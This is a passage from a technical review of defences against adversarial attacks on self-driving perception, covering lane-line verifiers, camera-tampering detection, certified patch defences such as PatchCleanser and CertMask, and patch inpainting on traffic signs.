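where $c$ is the network's confidence. At a confidence of 0.3, for example, the cautious path gets 70% of the weight. The system also keeps the last seven detections, covering 0.35 seconds, and uses the most confident one. Meanwhile the controller takes the narrowed lane into account and the car brakes if it is going too fast.

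In a driving simulator, Jiao and colleagues varied the patch's position and the share of its surface that the attacker could alter. The car drifted 0.8 to 1.2 m with the original OpenPilot, enough to leave the lane, but 0.1 to 0.4 m with the new system, which kept it in the lane. The new system reduced the drift by 55 to 91%, depending on the patch. On recorded highway images, where the original drift exceeded 1.5 m, it reduced the drift by about 67%.

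This is much better than any of the five filters achieved without harming normal driving, but the evidence has two important gaps. Jiao and colleagues did not test a patch designed to keep the network's confidence high, which is the obvious way to attack a system that detects attacks by a drop in confidence. They also gave no false-alarm rate for ordinary conditions such as rain or worn lane lines. Both gaps matter because a false alarm here can make the car brake hard.

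The system is only partly model-agnostic. The memory of recent detections, the braking rule and the switch to cautious driving could work with any lane detector that gives a confidence score. Monte Carlo dropout requires access to the network's internal layers, and the narrowed lane depends on uncertainty estimates that many detectors do not provide. The planner and controller also need changes. A carmaker without access to its lane detector's internal layers could use the simpler parts, but Jiao and colleagues did not measure how much protection those parts give without the dropout estimates.

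## A separate network that checks whether detected lanes are real

Jiao and colleagues' system looks for problems in the lane detector's internal layers, so it needs access to them. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) describes a check on the detector's output that needs only the reported lane lines and the camera image. A small neural network takes the strip of image under each reported line and classifies the line as real or fake. The car can then discard the fake lines before the steering software uses them.

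### Why checking is easier than finding

A lane detector has to find an unknown number of lines in a changing scene. The verifier receives the position of one line and only has to decide whether it is real. Xu and colleagues argue that a much smaller and faster network can do this second task. Keeping the verifier separate also means that nobody has to retrain the detector with security as a second goal.

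Another reason to expect the check to help is that a bounded perturbation changes each pixel very little. Even if it makes a detector detect a line across bare asphalt, the strip under the line still looks like bare asphalt. However, the verifier is also a neural network, so an attacker who knows about it can try to fool it in the same way. The value of the defence depends largely on how much harder it is to fool both networks at once.

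### Straightening a line

Lane lines lean, curve and shrink with distance, and a small network would struggle with so many shapes. Xu and colleagues remove most of this variety by straightening each line before the verifier receives it:

1. Fit a cubic curve through the reported points by least squares, which means choosing the curve with the smallest total squared error.
2. At each point on the curve, calculate the tangent and take a short row of pixels across the line, centred on that point.
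3. Turn all the rows horizontal and stack them in order.
4. Resize the stack to 128 pixels along the line by 40 pixels across it.

Lane lines mostly run up the image, so it is convenient to write the sideways position $x$ as a function of the height $y$:

$$x = f(y) = ay^3 + by^2 + cy + d.$$

The tangent then points along $(f'(y),\, 1)$, and the row of pixels across the line follows the perpendicular direction

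$$n(y) = \frac{(1,\; -f'(y))}{\sqrt{1 + f'(y)^2}}.$$

Suppose the line passes through the point (300, 200) and moves half a pixel sideways for each pixel of height, so $f'(y) = 0.5$. The perpendicular direction is (0.89, −0.45), and the pixel ten steps across from the line comes from about (308.9, 195.5).

After straightening, a real line appears as a pale stripe or a column of dashes down the middle of the strip, whichever way the road bends. If a reported line veers away from the real one, the paint shifts to the side of the strip and the middle shows only asphalt. Xu and colleagues also tried converting the image to a view from above before cutting the strip, but this helped little.

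### Three layers

The verifier has two convolutional layers and one linear layer. A convolutional layer moves small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. These filters are 3 by 3 and move three pixels at a time, so neighbouring positions do not overlap. A side of $n$ pixels therefore shrinks to

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-3}{3} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

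where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Stage | Size | Area of the strip behind each value |
|---|---|---|
| Straightened strip | 128 × 40 | 1 pixel |
| After the first convolutional layer | 42 × 13 | 3 × 3 pixels |
| After the second convolutional layer | 14 × 4 | 9 × 9 pixels |
| After the linear layer | real-or-fake score | nearly the whole strip |

After each convolutional layer, the network rescales the values to a standard range and replaces negative ones with zero. Each filter in the second layer produces 56 values, one for each 9 by 9 block of the strip. The linear layer multiplies all these values by weights and adds them up to get the score.

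### Training on invented false lines

Xu and colleagues had no collection of false lane lines to train on, so they made one from TuSimple. They cut strips along the hand-marked lines for the real examples, and for the false ones they drew curves that start on a real line near the car and drift away from it in the distance.

A road scene has only a few real lines, but a program can draw any number of false ones. Most of the fakes are also easy to recognise. Under the usual training loss, $-\log(p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, a mass of easy examples can outweigh the few hard ones. Xu and colleagues therefore used focal loss, which *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced for a similar imbalance in object detectors:

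$$FL(p_t) = -\alpha_t (1 - p_t)^{\gamma} \log(p_t).$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ balances the two classes, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the formula reduces the loss on easy examples. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\alpha_t$ left out, an easy example with $p_t = 0.95$ has an ordinary loss of 0.051 and a focal loss of 0.00013. For a hard example with $p_t = 0.3$, the losses are 1.20 and 0.59. One hard example counts as much as 23 easy ones under the ordinary loss and about 4,600 under focal loss.

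Xu and colleagues also trained the verifier adversarially, with a heavier penalty for accepting a fake line than for rejecting a real one. The defence remains model-agnostic because the lane detector's weights stay the same. Retraining the verifier also takes little compute because it has only three layers.

### Three attacks on LaneNet

The tests used LaneNet, a segmentation detector that Neven, De Brabandere and colleagues described in *Towards End-to-End Lane Detection* (2018). One branch marks the pixels that belong to lane lines. A second branch gives each of these pixels four numbers, which are similar for pixels on the same line and different for pixels on different lines. A grouping step then uses these numbers to separate the lines. LaneNet scored 96.4% on TuSimple, half a percentage point below the best contest entry.

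Xu and colleagues chose a false line as the target for each attack, then used PGD to make LaneNet's first branch mark it. They tried three kinds of attack on images of 512 by 288 pixels:

- The bounded perturbation could change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.
- The fixed patch was a square of 100 by 100 pixels, about 7% of the image, centred on a point of the target line. It resembles a sticker on the camera lens.
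- The scaled patch had the same size at the bottom of the image, where it corresponds to a patch of road about 3 feet (0.9 m) square. It shrank with distance, as a real patch on the road would.

Intersection over union (IoU) measured the attacker's control. It is the area shared by the detected lines and the target, divided by the total area that the two cover. The bounded attack reached an average IoU of 0.720 and left no trace of the real lines. LaneNet's IoU with the real lines on clean images was lower.

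The patches had much less control over LaneNet's output, with an IoU of 0.205 for the fixed patch and 0.082 for the scaled one. They changed the output only in a small area around them, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that LaneNet relies strongly on local detail. This is a little surprising, because Neven and colleagues note that segmentation networks take in a wide area of the image and can estimate lines even where no markings are visible. Perhaps LaneNet uses the wider scene to fill gaps but relies more on local evidence when it is strong.

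A local error can still matter if it bends the line the car is following. Xu and colleagues show example images of such bends but did not simulate driving. They also did not test the 36 m dirty road patch, which is much larger than the patches they used.

### What the verifier caught

Xu and colleagues set the verifier's threshold so that it rejected 5% of the real lines in a separate validation set. They then ran the verifier on the TuSimple test images, with and without attacks designed to fool both LaneNet and the verifier.

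| Attack | Adaptive? | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | IoU with target, without and with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | No | 4.0% | 3.9% | 0.720, 0.031 |
| Bounded | Yes | 4.3% | 9.8% | 0.720, 0.046 |
| Fixed patch | No | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.205, 0.001 |
| Fixed patch | Yes | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.205, 0.001 |
| Scaled patch | No | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.082, 0.002 |
| Scaled patch | Yes | 4.5% | 2.3% | 0.082, 0.002 |

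(The IoU without the verifier comes from the non-adaptive attack in each case.)

These results are much better than any image filter achieved against the dirty road patch, though the attacks were different. The fixed patch was the easiest to detect, even though it changed LaneNet's output more than the scaled patch did. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large patch is a more noticeable anomaly and therefore harder to disguise.

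The verifier also adds little time. With LaneNet on a GTX 1080 desktop graphics card, it reduced the speed from 29.8 to 27 frames per second, or from about 34 to 37 milliseconds per frame. That is still faster than the 20 frames per second that OpenPilot uses, although a car's computer may be slower than a desktop card. The verifier would roughly double the time per frame for a faster detector such as UltraFast, for which Sato and Chen cite a speed of more than 300 frames per second, or about 3 milliseconds per frame.

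Xu and colleagues also tested an even simpler verifier, a purely linear model. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, it missed 96.6% of the fakes from the bounded attack, 87.9% from fixed patches and 92.1% from scaled patches. Rejecting 5% of all lines at random would miss 95%, so the linear model was nearly useless. Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers do better because they can use local features. A linear model can compare the average brightness of the strip's middle and sides, so the convolutional verifier probably relies on something more detailed, such as the edges of the paint.

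### The price of fewer false alarms

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, if a frame contains four real lines and the errors are independent, the verifier will reject at least one of them in about 19% of frames. A carmaker would surely want a lower rate, and Xu and colleagues report what that would do to the miss rate:

| False-alarm rate | Bounded, non-adaptive | Bounded, adaptive | Fixed patch, adaptive | Scaled patch, adaptive |
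|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the checking network misses about half of the false lines from the adaptive bounded attack. Its miss rates for patch attacks stay below 10%.

The area under the curve, the usual summary score, makes this problem hard to see because it covers all possible thresholds, many of which would cause false alarms far too often for a car. It is the probability that the verifier rates a randomly chosen real line as more genuine than a randomly chosen fake. For the adaptive bounded attack it is 0.971, where 1 would be perfect.

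Combining several frames might help, since an isolated false alarm would then do no harm, but not if the same worn line looked fake in every frame. Xu and colleagues judged each image separately, so their results do not show whether false alarms are more often isolated or repeated.

### How strong was the adaptive attack?

PGD needs a gradient for every pixel, but Xu and colleagues could not propagate gradients back through the straightening step, so they split their adaptive attack into two stages. They first altered the image until LaneNet detected the false line. Then they straightened that line into a strip, altered the strip until the verifier accepted it, and copied the changes back into the image.

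The weakness is that neither stage accounts for its effect on the other. Changes that make the strip look real may weaken the false line in LaneNet's output. If the line then moves by a few pixels, the verifier receives a different strip from the one the attacker prepared.

The IoU figures suggest something like this happened. Dividing the remaining IoU by the miss rate gives about 0.79 for the non-adaptive bounded attack and 0.47 for the adaptive one. The calculation is rough because the IoU is an average over scenes and the miss rate counts lines, but the false lines that got past the verifier seem to have matched the attacker's target less well in the adaptive attack.

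Xu and colleagues tested the interaction by repeating the two stages up to four times. This weakened the attack, reducing the miss rate from 9.8% to 4.4%. They concluded that repetition may improve the first stage but does more harm to the second. An attack that gets weaker with more computation is poorly optimised, so 9.8% may not be the most an attacker could achieve.

Better methods exist for attacking two networks together. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Carlini, 2021) describes an attack on four defences that pair a classifier with a detector of adversarial images. Each step targets either the classifier or the detector, with the gradients adjusted so that progress against one does not undo progress against the other. The attack reduced the accuracy of all four defences to 0%, and they detected none of the attacked images.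 None of the four was a lane verifier, but an attacker would likewise have to fool both the lane detector and the network that checks it.

The straightening step is also unlikely to stop a determined attacker. Least-squares fitting has an exact formula that gradients can pass through, and Neven and colleagues trained part of their own system this way. An attacker might not need those gradients. The attacker chooses the false line and so knows in advance where the strip will be, and a program could adjust the same pixels against both networks at once. Xu and colleagues leave an attack that uses gradients through the whole system to future work.

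The patch tests have a different problem, which may make their low miss rates too optimistic. To make the attack more stable, Xu and colleagues cut the strip along the line the attacker wanted, even though LaneNet's actual output was often quite different. Most of the strip around a line that follows real paint and bends only near the patch would show real paint, so the verifier might well accept it.

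### Other detectors and other roads

Xu and colleagues tested the verifier only with LaneNet. They expected their results to apply to other lane detectors, because the verifier needs only the positions of the lines. Any detector that reports positions could use it, but other detectors make different errors. In one of Sato and Chen's tests, the road patch bent SCNN's lines sharply, while PolyLaneNet's lines stayed roughly parallel to the real ones. All the fakes in the verifier's training data started on a real line and drifted away, so none ran parallel to a real line from the start. The verifier might easily reject such a line, since the line's strip would show mostly asphalt, but that needs testing.

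Ordinary detection errors could cause more trouble. On clean TuSimple images, Sato and Chen measured the accuracy of the two lines bordering the car's own lane as 94% for LaneATT and 72% for PolyLaneNet. If a detector often places lines slightly to one side, the paint will be off-centre in the strip, and the verifier may reject lines that the car could have followed safely. The verifier would probably need a separate threshold for each new detector, and perhaps separate training examples.

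The range of roads is just as narrow. Xu and colleagues trained and tested both networks on TuSimple, which contains highway images in good or medium weather. Shadows and reflections reduced lane detectors' accuracy in tests by Zhang and colleagues, and might mislead the verifier too. Zhang and colleagues also describe CULane, a more varied dataset of over 130,000 images, about 72% of which show difficult conditions such as heavy traffic or glare.

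*A multi-dimensional collaborative strategy for Robust lane detection under AI safety consideration* (2026) uses CULane and reports an average accuracy gain of 27.3% over undefended detectors. Its defence combines image purification with changes to the detector and its training, so it would not suit a carmaker that cannot modify its detector.

The verifier is probably weakest against attacks that put a visible line on the road. In the field test of *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, the stripes of sunlight were about 13.7 cm wide, and the painted lines beside them were 16 cm. A strip cut along one of those stripes would show a straight, pale band of nearly the right width. The verifier would probably accept both this band and a line of white paint. It might do better against a line as thin as the 1 cm sticker that fooled the Tesla.

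Checking the lanes is also not enough if the car uses other information to steer. Dinashi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, tested a simulated car in which a second neural network chose the steering angle from both the detected lanes and the camera image. Bounded attacks on the steering network quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane detector needed much larger changes to do similar harm. A lane verifier could miss an attack on the steering network because the detected lanes may still be correct.

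### Checking the camera images instead

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) instead check the camera images for signs of tampering. They designed their detector, also called AD², for end-to-end driving systems, which turn sensor data directly into a driving plan and may never output lane lines.

The researchers first measured how much damage attacks could do in closed-loop tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, where each steering error changed the images the cameras captured next. One attack blurred the images, as sound waves can when they disturb a camera's stabiliser. Another added "ghost" objects with a bounded perturbation, and a third imitated electromagnetic interference, which puts coloured strips across the image.

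The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. Constant blur cut the Transfuser system's score from 100 to 0.13, with 11 collisions. Blurring only every eleventh frame, or about two frames a second, still cut it to 36. The scores are noisy because all the tests used a single route of 1,130 m. A second system, Interfuser, scored 74 without an attack because it ran out of time, but it scored 100 in some runs with interference.

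AD² takes the images from the left, centre and right cameras at two consecutive moments. A network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One module then compares the overlapping views from the three cameras, and another compares the two moments. The final layer classifies the current images as clean or as one of the three attacks.

AD² made no errors on 4,450 test examples, 1,780 of them clean, and took only 0.16 milliseconds per example on a workstation graphics card. No false alarms in 1,780 independent examples would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, and images from one simulated route are far from independent. Sahu and colleagues tested AD² only on recorded images with the attacks added afterwards. Their closed-loop tests measured only the attacks, so they do not show whether an alarm from AD² would have prevented a crash.

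The perfect score also depends on training on the same attacks. When Sahu and colleagues tried methods that learn only what normal images look like, the blurred images stood out, but images with ghost objects or interference were hard to tell from clean ones. They also did not test adaptive attacks, which they argue would need impractically precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. This argument is reasonable for blur and interference, but it does not cover the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally.

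AD² and the lane verifier could partly complement each other. If tampering makes real lines vanish, the verifier would have nothing to check, but AD² might detect the tampering. The verifier can identify which line is false, while AD² can only report that the images are suspect. AD² needs several cameras with overlapping views. Neither seems likely to catch a stripe of sunlight or paint, which would look the same in every camera from one moment to the next.

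Neither defence includes a response to an alarm. The bounded attack on LaneNet erased the real lines, so removing the false ones would leave the car with no lanes. Xu and colleagues leave open which response is safest. It could be a cautious mode like the one Jiao and colleagues designed, with the same risk of needless braking after a false alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely, but they have not yet built one.

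## Masking parts of a sign to prove that a patch cannot change the answer

The lane verifier and AD² can report that something is wrong but cannot supply the right answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence that can do so for image classifiers. It always returns a label, and for some images a proof guarantees that no patch up to a chosen size can make that label wrong. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence.

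PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with blank squares called masks. A mask that hides the whole patch stops it from influencing the answer, but the defender does not know where the patch is, and most masks leave some of it visible. The defender therefore has to work out which of the answers for the masked images can be trusted.

### Covering every possible patch

A mask of 24 by 24 pixels has about 40,000 possible positions in an image of 224 by 224, which is too many to test. PatchCleanser instead uses a small grid of larger, overlapping masks. If the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask must have a width of at least

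$$m = p + s - 1 .$$

A patch that sticks out of one mask by a single pixel then fits completely inside the next.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied the method to GTSRB, the German set of single-sign images. In one of their set-ups, the images were 32 pixels wide, the patch was 5 pixels wide and the masks started 5 pixels apart, so each mask was 9 pixels wide. From left to right, the masks cover pixels 0–8, 5–13, 10–18, 15–23, 20–28 and 23–31. A patch on pixels 4–8 fits inside the first mask, and one on pixels 5–9 fits inside the second. Repeating the six positions from top to bottom gives a grid of 36 masks.

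### Two rounds of masks

For most positions of the patch, only one of the 36 masks hides it completely. The attack may survive the other 35, and a simple vote would then favour the wrong answer by 35 to 1. PatchCleanser therefore uses a second round of masks to test the minority answers:

1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, find the most common answer. For each mask that gave a different one, keep that mask in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the two-mask answers match the first mask's answer, return it.
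3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the most common answer.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a stop sign "speed limit 80". With 34 of the masks, the answer is still "speed limit 80". Mask A hides the whole patch and changes the answer to "stop", while mask B hides only part of it and changes the answer to "no entry". The answer stays "stop" when any second mask is added to A, so "stop" passes the test. "No entry" fails because adding A to B changes the answer to "stop".

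The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks when there is no patch. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, some mask A hides it. With A in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the answer is right whichever second mask is added. Step 1 cannot return a wrong answer, because a unanimous result includes the right answer from A. Step 2 cannot either, because adding A to any mask that gives a wrong answer produces the right one, and the mismatch rules the wrong answer out. Step 3 cannot return a wrong answer because, if the most common answer is wrong, A's answer is in the minority and passes the test in step 2, which ends the procedure.

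To certify an image, the defender has to check every pair. The order of the two masks makes no difference, and pairing a mask with itself is the same as using it alone, so 36 masks require

$$\frac{36 \times 35}{2} + 36 = 630 + 36 = 666$$

predictions. A single wrong answer among the 666 means no certificate. Classifying an image takes less work, since 36 predictions are enough when they all agree, and the procedure never needs more than 666.

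### Why the method struggled with traffic signs

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with a vision transformer on ImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories. They certified 62.1% of the images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, and clean accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 83.9%.

Saxena and colleagues tested two classifiers on traffic signs, a small network with five convolutional layers and a much larger ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 used images 128 pixels wide, with patches of 20 pixels and masks of 38. The patch covered 2.4% of the image for both networks. With normal training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images for the small network and 4.8% for the ResNet-50.

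Masks over the middle of the sign caused the certification failures. Masks at the border of the image raised the small network's error rate to only about 3%, but each of the four central masks raised it to between 50 and 59%. The central masks can hide the digits of a speed limit, without which signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the test received a certificate. A dog in a photograph is usually still recognisable when a mask covers part of it, but the meaning of a sign often depends on one small symbol.

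Smaller masks would hide less, but the defender would need more of them. On a 32-pixel image, a 14 by 14 grid of masks would reduce the width of each mask from 9 pixels to 6, but raise the number of predictions needed for a certificate from 666 to 19,306.

### Training the classifier on masked signs

Saxena and colleagues instead kept the 36 masks and trained the classifier to cope with them. In their "mask-aware training", every training image has two of the defence's own masks on it:

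$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{(i,j)\sim\pi}\; L\big(\theta,\; x \cdot m_i \cdot m_j,\; y\big).$$

The masks $m_i$ and $m_j$ equal 0 inside the blank square and 1 elsewhere, and $\pi$ is the rule for choosing them. The program picks the first mask from the central 16 half of the time and from all 36 otherwise, so the classifier trains more often on images with a hidden centre. It picks the second mask at random from all 36. The defence itself does not change, so the proof still holds.

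The table compares the two kinds of training. All figures are percentages of the same 2,000 test images.

| Classifier and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patch, no defence | Patch, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, masked | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
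| ResNet-50, masked | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

Both normally trained classifiers did slightly better against real patches without PatchCleanser than with it. Saxena and colleagues explain that the masks themselves caused too many errors. The attack was also fairly weak. It placed each patch at one random position, and the classifiers still identified about three quarters of the signs correctly. When Xiang and colleagues gave an attacker ten random positions and more computing time, the accuracy of undefended vision transformers fell to 0% on all three sets of photographs they tested. A stronger attack on the signs could easily make the classifiers do worse without PatchCleanser than with it.

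The results with masked training are more encouraging. The defended ResNet-50 was 85.7% accurate against patches designed for the undefended classifier, though an adaptive attacker might reduce that. No attacker who stays within the assumed limits can reduce its accuracy below 60.0% on these images.

Saxena and colleagues' defence lowers accuracy on clean images to 93.7%, from 99.2% for an undefended, normally trained ResNet-50, so the error rate rises from 0.8% to 6.3%. The losses they report are smaller, at 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points, because they compare their classifiers with normally trained ones that also use PatchCleanser. Some of the added errors probably come from the second round of masks. If one mask hides the digits of a 50 sign and the classifier predicts "30" whichever second mask is added, step 2 returns "30" even though the most common prediction was right.

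Saxena and colleagues do not report certified accuracy by type of sign after masked training, so it is also unclear which signs benefited. Training cannot recover digits that the masks hide completely, and the classifier must then rely on what remains visible around them. The gains may have come mostly from signs with distinctive shapes or colours, and speed limits may still be hard to certify.

Saxena and colleagues' comparison with "original" PatchCleanser is not entirely fair either, because their baseline leaves out a form of masked training called Cutout. Xiang and colleagues call masked training optional, but they use Cutout by default. It blanks out two large squares at random places in each training image. It mattered most for a dataset of house numbers, where a ResNet's certified accuracy was 0.9% without Cutout and 65.3% with it. Another form of masked training, from *Revisiting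 Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), improved PatchCleanser on ordinary photographs. Saxena and colleagues therefore show that sign classifiers need some kind of masked training, but not that their kind is better than the earlier ones.

### Is it still model-agnostic?

PatchCleanser needs only the classifier's labels and works with any type of network, so the method itself is model-agnostic. This holds in practice on ImageNet, where a vision transformer without Cutout training still reached 59.4% certified accuracy, only 2.7 points less than with that training.

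For traffic signs, the method is model-agnostic only in a weaker sense, because the masked training works for different types of network but changes their weights. A carmaker that put PatchCleanser around a sealed, normally trained sign recogniser would get almost no guarantee.

The carmaker could still ask its supplier for a classifier trained on masked signs. This would demand less of the supplier than adversarial training, because it would not need to generate any attacks. The carmaker could then check the classifier without seeing the weights, by running the 666 predictions on its own labelled images. But requiring a new classifier gives up the main advantage of a model-agnostic defence, which is that it can protect a system already on the road.

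### Which attacks the guarantee covers

The GTSRB certificates cover one patch that fits inside an upright square of 5 by 5 pixels, or 20 by 20 for the ResNet-50. If the image shows an area 75 cm wide, this square corresponds to a sticker about 12 cm wide. A square sticker turned by 45° takes up more width and height, so it fits only if its area is at most half that of the upright square.

The two-bar RP2 stickers cover about 19% of the sign, well outside these limits. A single mask large enough to hide both bars would also hide most of what identifies the sign. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by using pairs of masks in each round, but to certify an image, the classifier must then be right under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks there are 66,711 such combinations, and four masks can hide almost a third of a 32-pixel image. Even on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 45.8%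 for two patches of 1% each, against 63.2% for one patch of 2%.

Attackers can also use long, thin stickers. Xiang and colleagues designed six mask shapes that together cover any rectangular patch of up to 1% of the pixels. With these masks, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be square.

An attack along the edge of the sign is even harder to cover. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, used a segmentation program to find a sign's outline, then a generative network to fill a thin ring around it with an adversarial pattern. The ring leaves the symbol in the middle untouched and is hard to notice because the network learned to match the sign's colours and texture. Its thickness was 4% of the image's width, and it covered less than 10% of the pixels on average. At their best, the digital attacks succeeded 80 to 92% of the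 time, depending on the classifier. When the signs were printed on paper and photographed from 0.5 to 1.5 m away, they fooled the classifier they were designed for in 78% of cases and three others in 43 to 52%.

A square mask that hides the whole ring must also hide the whole sign, so PatchCleanser offers no guarantee against this attack. The ring's area is a smaller problem, since one of the ResNet-50's masks already covers almost 9% of the image. Ji and colleagues did not test PatchCleanser or any other defence. Masked training might make the attack more effective, because it teaches the classifier to rely more on the outer parts of the sign.

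Saxena and colleagues added all their patches digitally, which matters less for a proof than for an ordinary test because the proof covers any pixel values inside the patch, including the colours of a printed sticker. Blur is more of a concern because it can spread the patch's colours to pixels just outside the mask. The defender can allow for this by assuming a slightly larger patch. On ImageNet, overestimating the patch's size barely changed clean accuracy and lowered certified accuracy only gradually.

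Using 2,000 of the 12,630 test images adds an uncertainty of about two percentage points to the 60.0% figure, too little to affect the main result. A bigger weakness is that Saxena and colleagues trained each classifier only once. The tests also began with an image of a single sign, so the guarantee does not cover hiding attacks.

### Certificates on the road

A certificate applies to a labelled test image. On the road there is no label, so the car cannot check whether the 666 answers are correct. It could check whether they all match the classifier's answer on the unmasked image, but *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this check can never certify a successfully attacked version of a certified image. The unmasked answer is wrong and the mask that hides the patch gives the right one, so the answers cannot all match. PatchCleanser still returns the right label in this case,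 but the car has no proof that it is right.

MRCert solves this by using up to four masks on the same image. On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, it returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the successfully attacked images. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. The extra masks make clean images harder to certify, and MRCert certified 57.8% of those, compared with 63.5% for PatchCURE. Certifying 50,000 images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues did not test traffic signs, where four masks would hide even more of the symbol.

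### A single round of masks

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid the second round. It places the masks more densely, so that at least $k$ of them hide any possible patch, and classifies the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that one, assuming that the $k$ masks that produced it hid the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

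In the main tests $k$ was 6, with three overlapping masks horizontally and two vertically. For an image of width $L$, a patch of width $p$ and masks of width $M$, this requires

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{3L}{M-p} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2L}{M-p} \right\rceil$$

masks, where the brackets mean rounding up. For ImageNet images 224 pixels wide, with patches of 32 pixels and masks of 48, the result is 42 × 28 = 1,176.

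With a vision transformer and a patch of this size, Lyu and colleagues report 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy for CertMask, compared with 62.1% certified accuracy for PatchCleanser. CertMask's certified accuracy is higher partly because it hides much less of the image. Its masks are 48 pixels wide instead of 64, and it never uses two at once.

CertMask needs many more masks than PatchCleanser. It makes 1,176 predictions for every image, while PatchCleanser makes 36 when the answers agree and at most 666 when they do not. Lyu and colleagues present CertMask's single round as a large reduction in computation, because the work grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of the number. They give no running times. On the graphics card that Xiang and colleagues used, one prediction took 16.7 milliseconds, so 1,176 in a row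 would take about 20 seconds. PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per image.

Lyu and colleagues prove that at least $k$ masks hide any patch, but not that their voting rule then picks the right label. Suppose six masks hide a patch on a stop sign and give "stop". A seventh, about five pixels further along, leaves only a thin strip of the patch visible and also gives "stop". If the other 1,169 masks give "speed limit 80", no label appears exactly six times, and the rule returns "speed limit 80". PatchCleanser's second round is designed to prevent this kind of error. Without a proof for the voting rule, CertMask's 75.5% is not a guaranteed minimum, whereas PatchCleanser's 62.1% is.

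## Finding and removing patches on signs, and attacks that look natural

PatchCleanser tries masks all over the image because it has no information about where the patch is. Many other defences search for the patch, then remove only that area. The rest of the sign stays intact, so a recogniser that was never trained on masked signs can often still classify it. But this approach has no proof of robustness, and if the search misses the patch, the attack reaches the recogniser unchanged.

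The simplest way to remove a patch is to paint it black, but the blacked-out area can hide the digits of a speed limit, as PatchCleanser's masks did. In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, Chen and Wei (2023) trained a network to fill that area with what was probably there before. They tested the method, called RLID (region localising and inpainting defence), on traffic signs, which is unusual for a defence of this kind.

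### How RLID finds a patch

Chen and Wei start from two properties of patches. A patch usually has an edge where its colours stop matching those around it. It also produces abnormally large values in the deeper layers of a neural network, which helps explain how such a small area can change the network's output.

RLID uses an encoder with eight blocks of convolutional layers to turn the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that represent what each part of the image contains. One decoder uses these maps to predict the patch's edge, another predicts the area inside it, and RLID combines the two predictions into a mask. A third decoder repaints the masked area.

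The small size of patches complicates the training. If a patch fills 3% of the image, an empty mask is correct for 97% of the pixels. Chen and Wei therefore give the two kinds of error different weights:

$$L = \mathrm{relu}(\hat{M} - M) + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{relu}(M - \hat{M}).$$

Here $M$ is the true mask, $\hat{M}$ is the predicted one, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term counts clean pixels that RLID marked as patch, and the second counts patch pixels that it missed. In a 10,000-pixel image with a 300-pixel patch, an empty mask has a loss of 300 when $\alpha = 1$. A mask that covers the whole patch plus 300 clean pixels has the same loss, although it removes the attack completely. With $\alpha = 10$, the losses are 3,000 and 300, so training favours the mask that covers the patch.

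### Repainting from the surroundings

A sign has little in common with the trees behind it, so the average colours of the whole image are a poor guide to what the patch covers. RLID uses only a ring around the patch. It rescales each value $x$ in the patch area to match that ring:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu_p}{\sigma_p} \cdot \sigma_r + \mu_r ,$$

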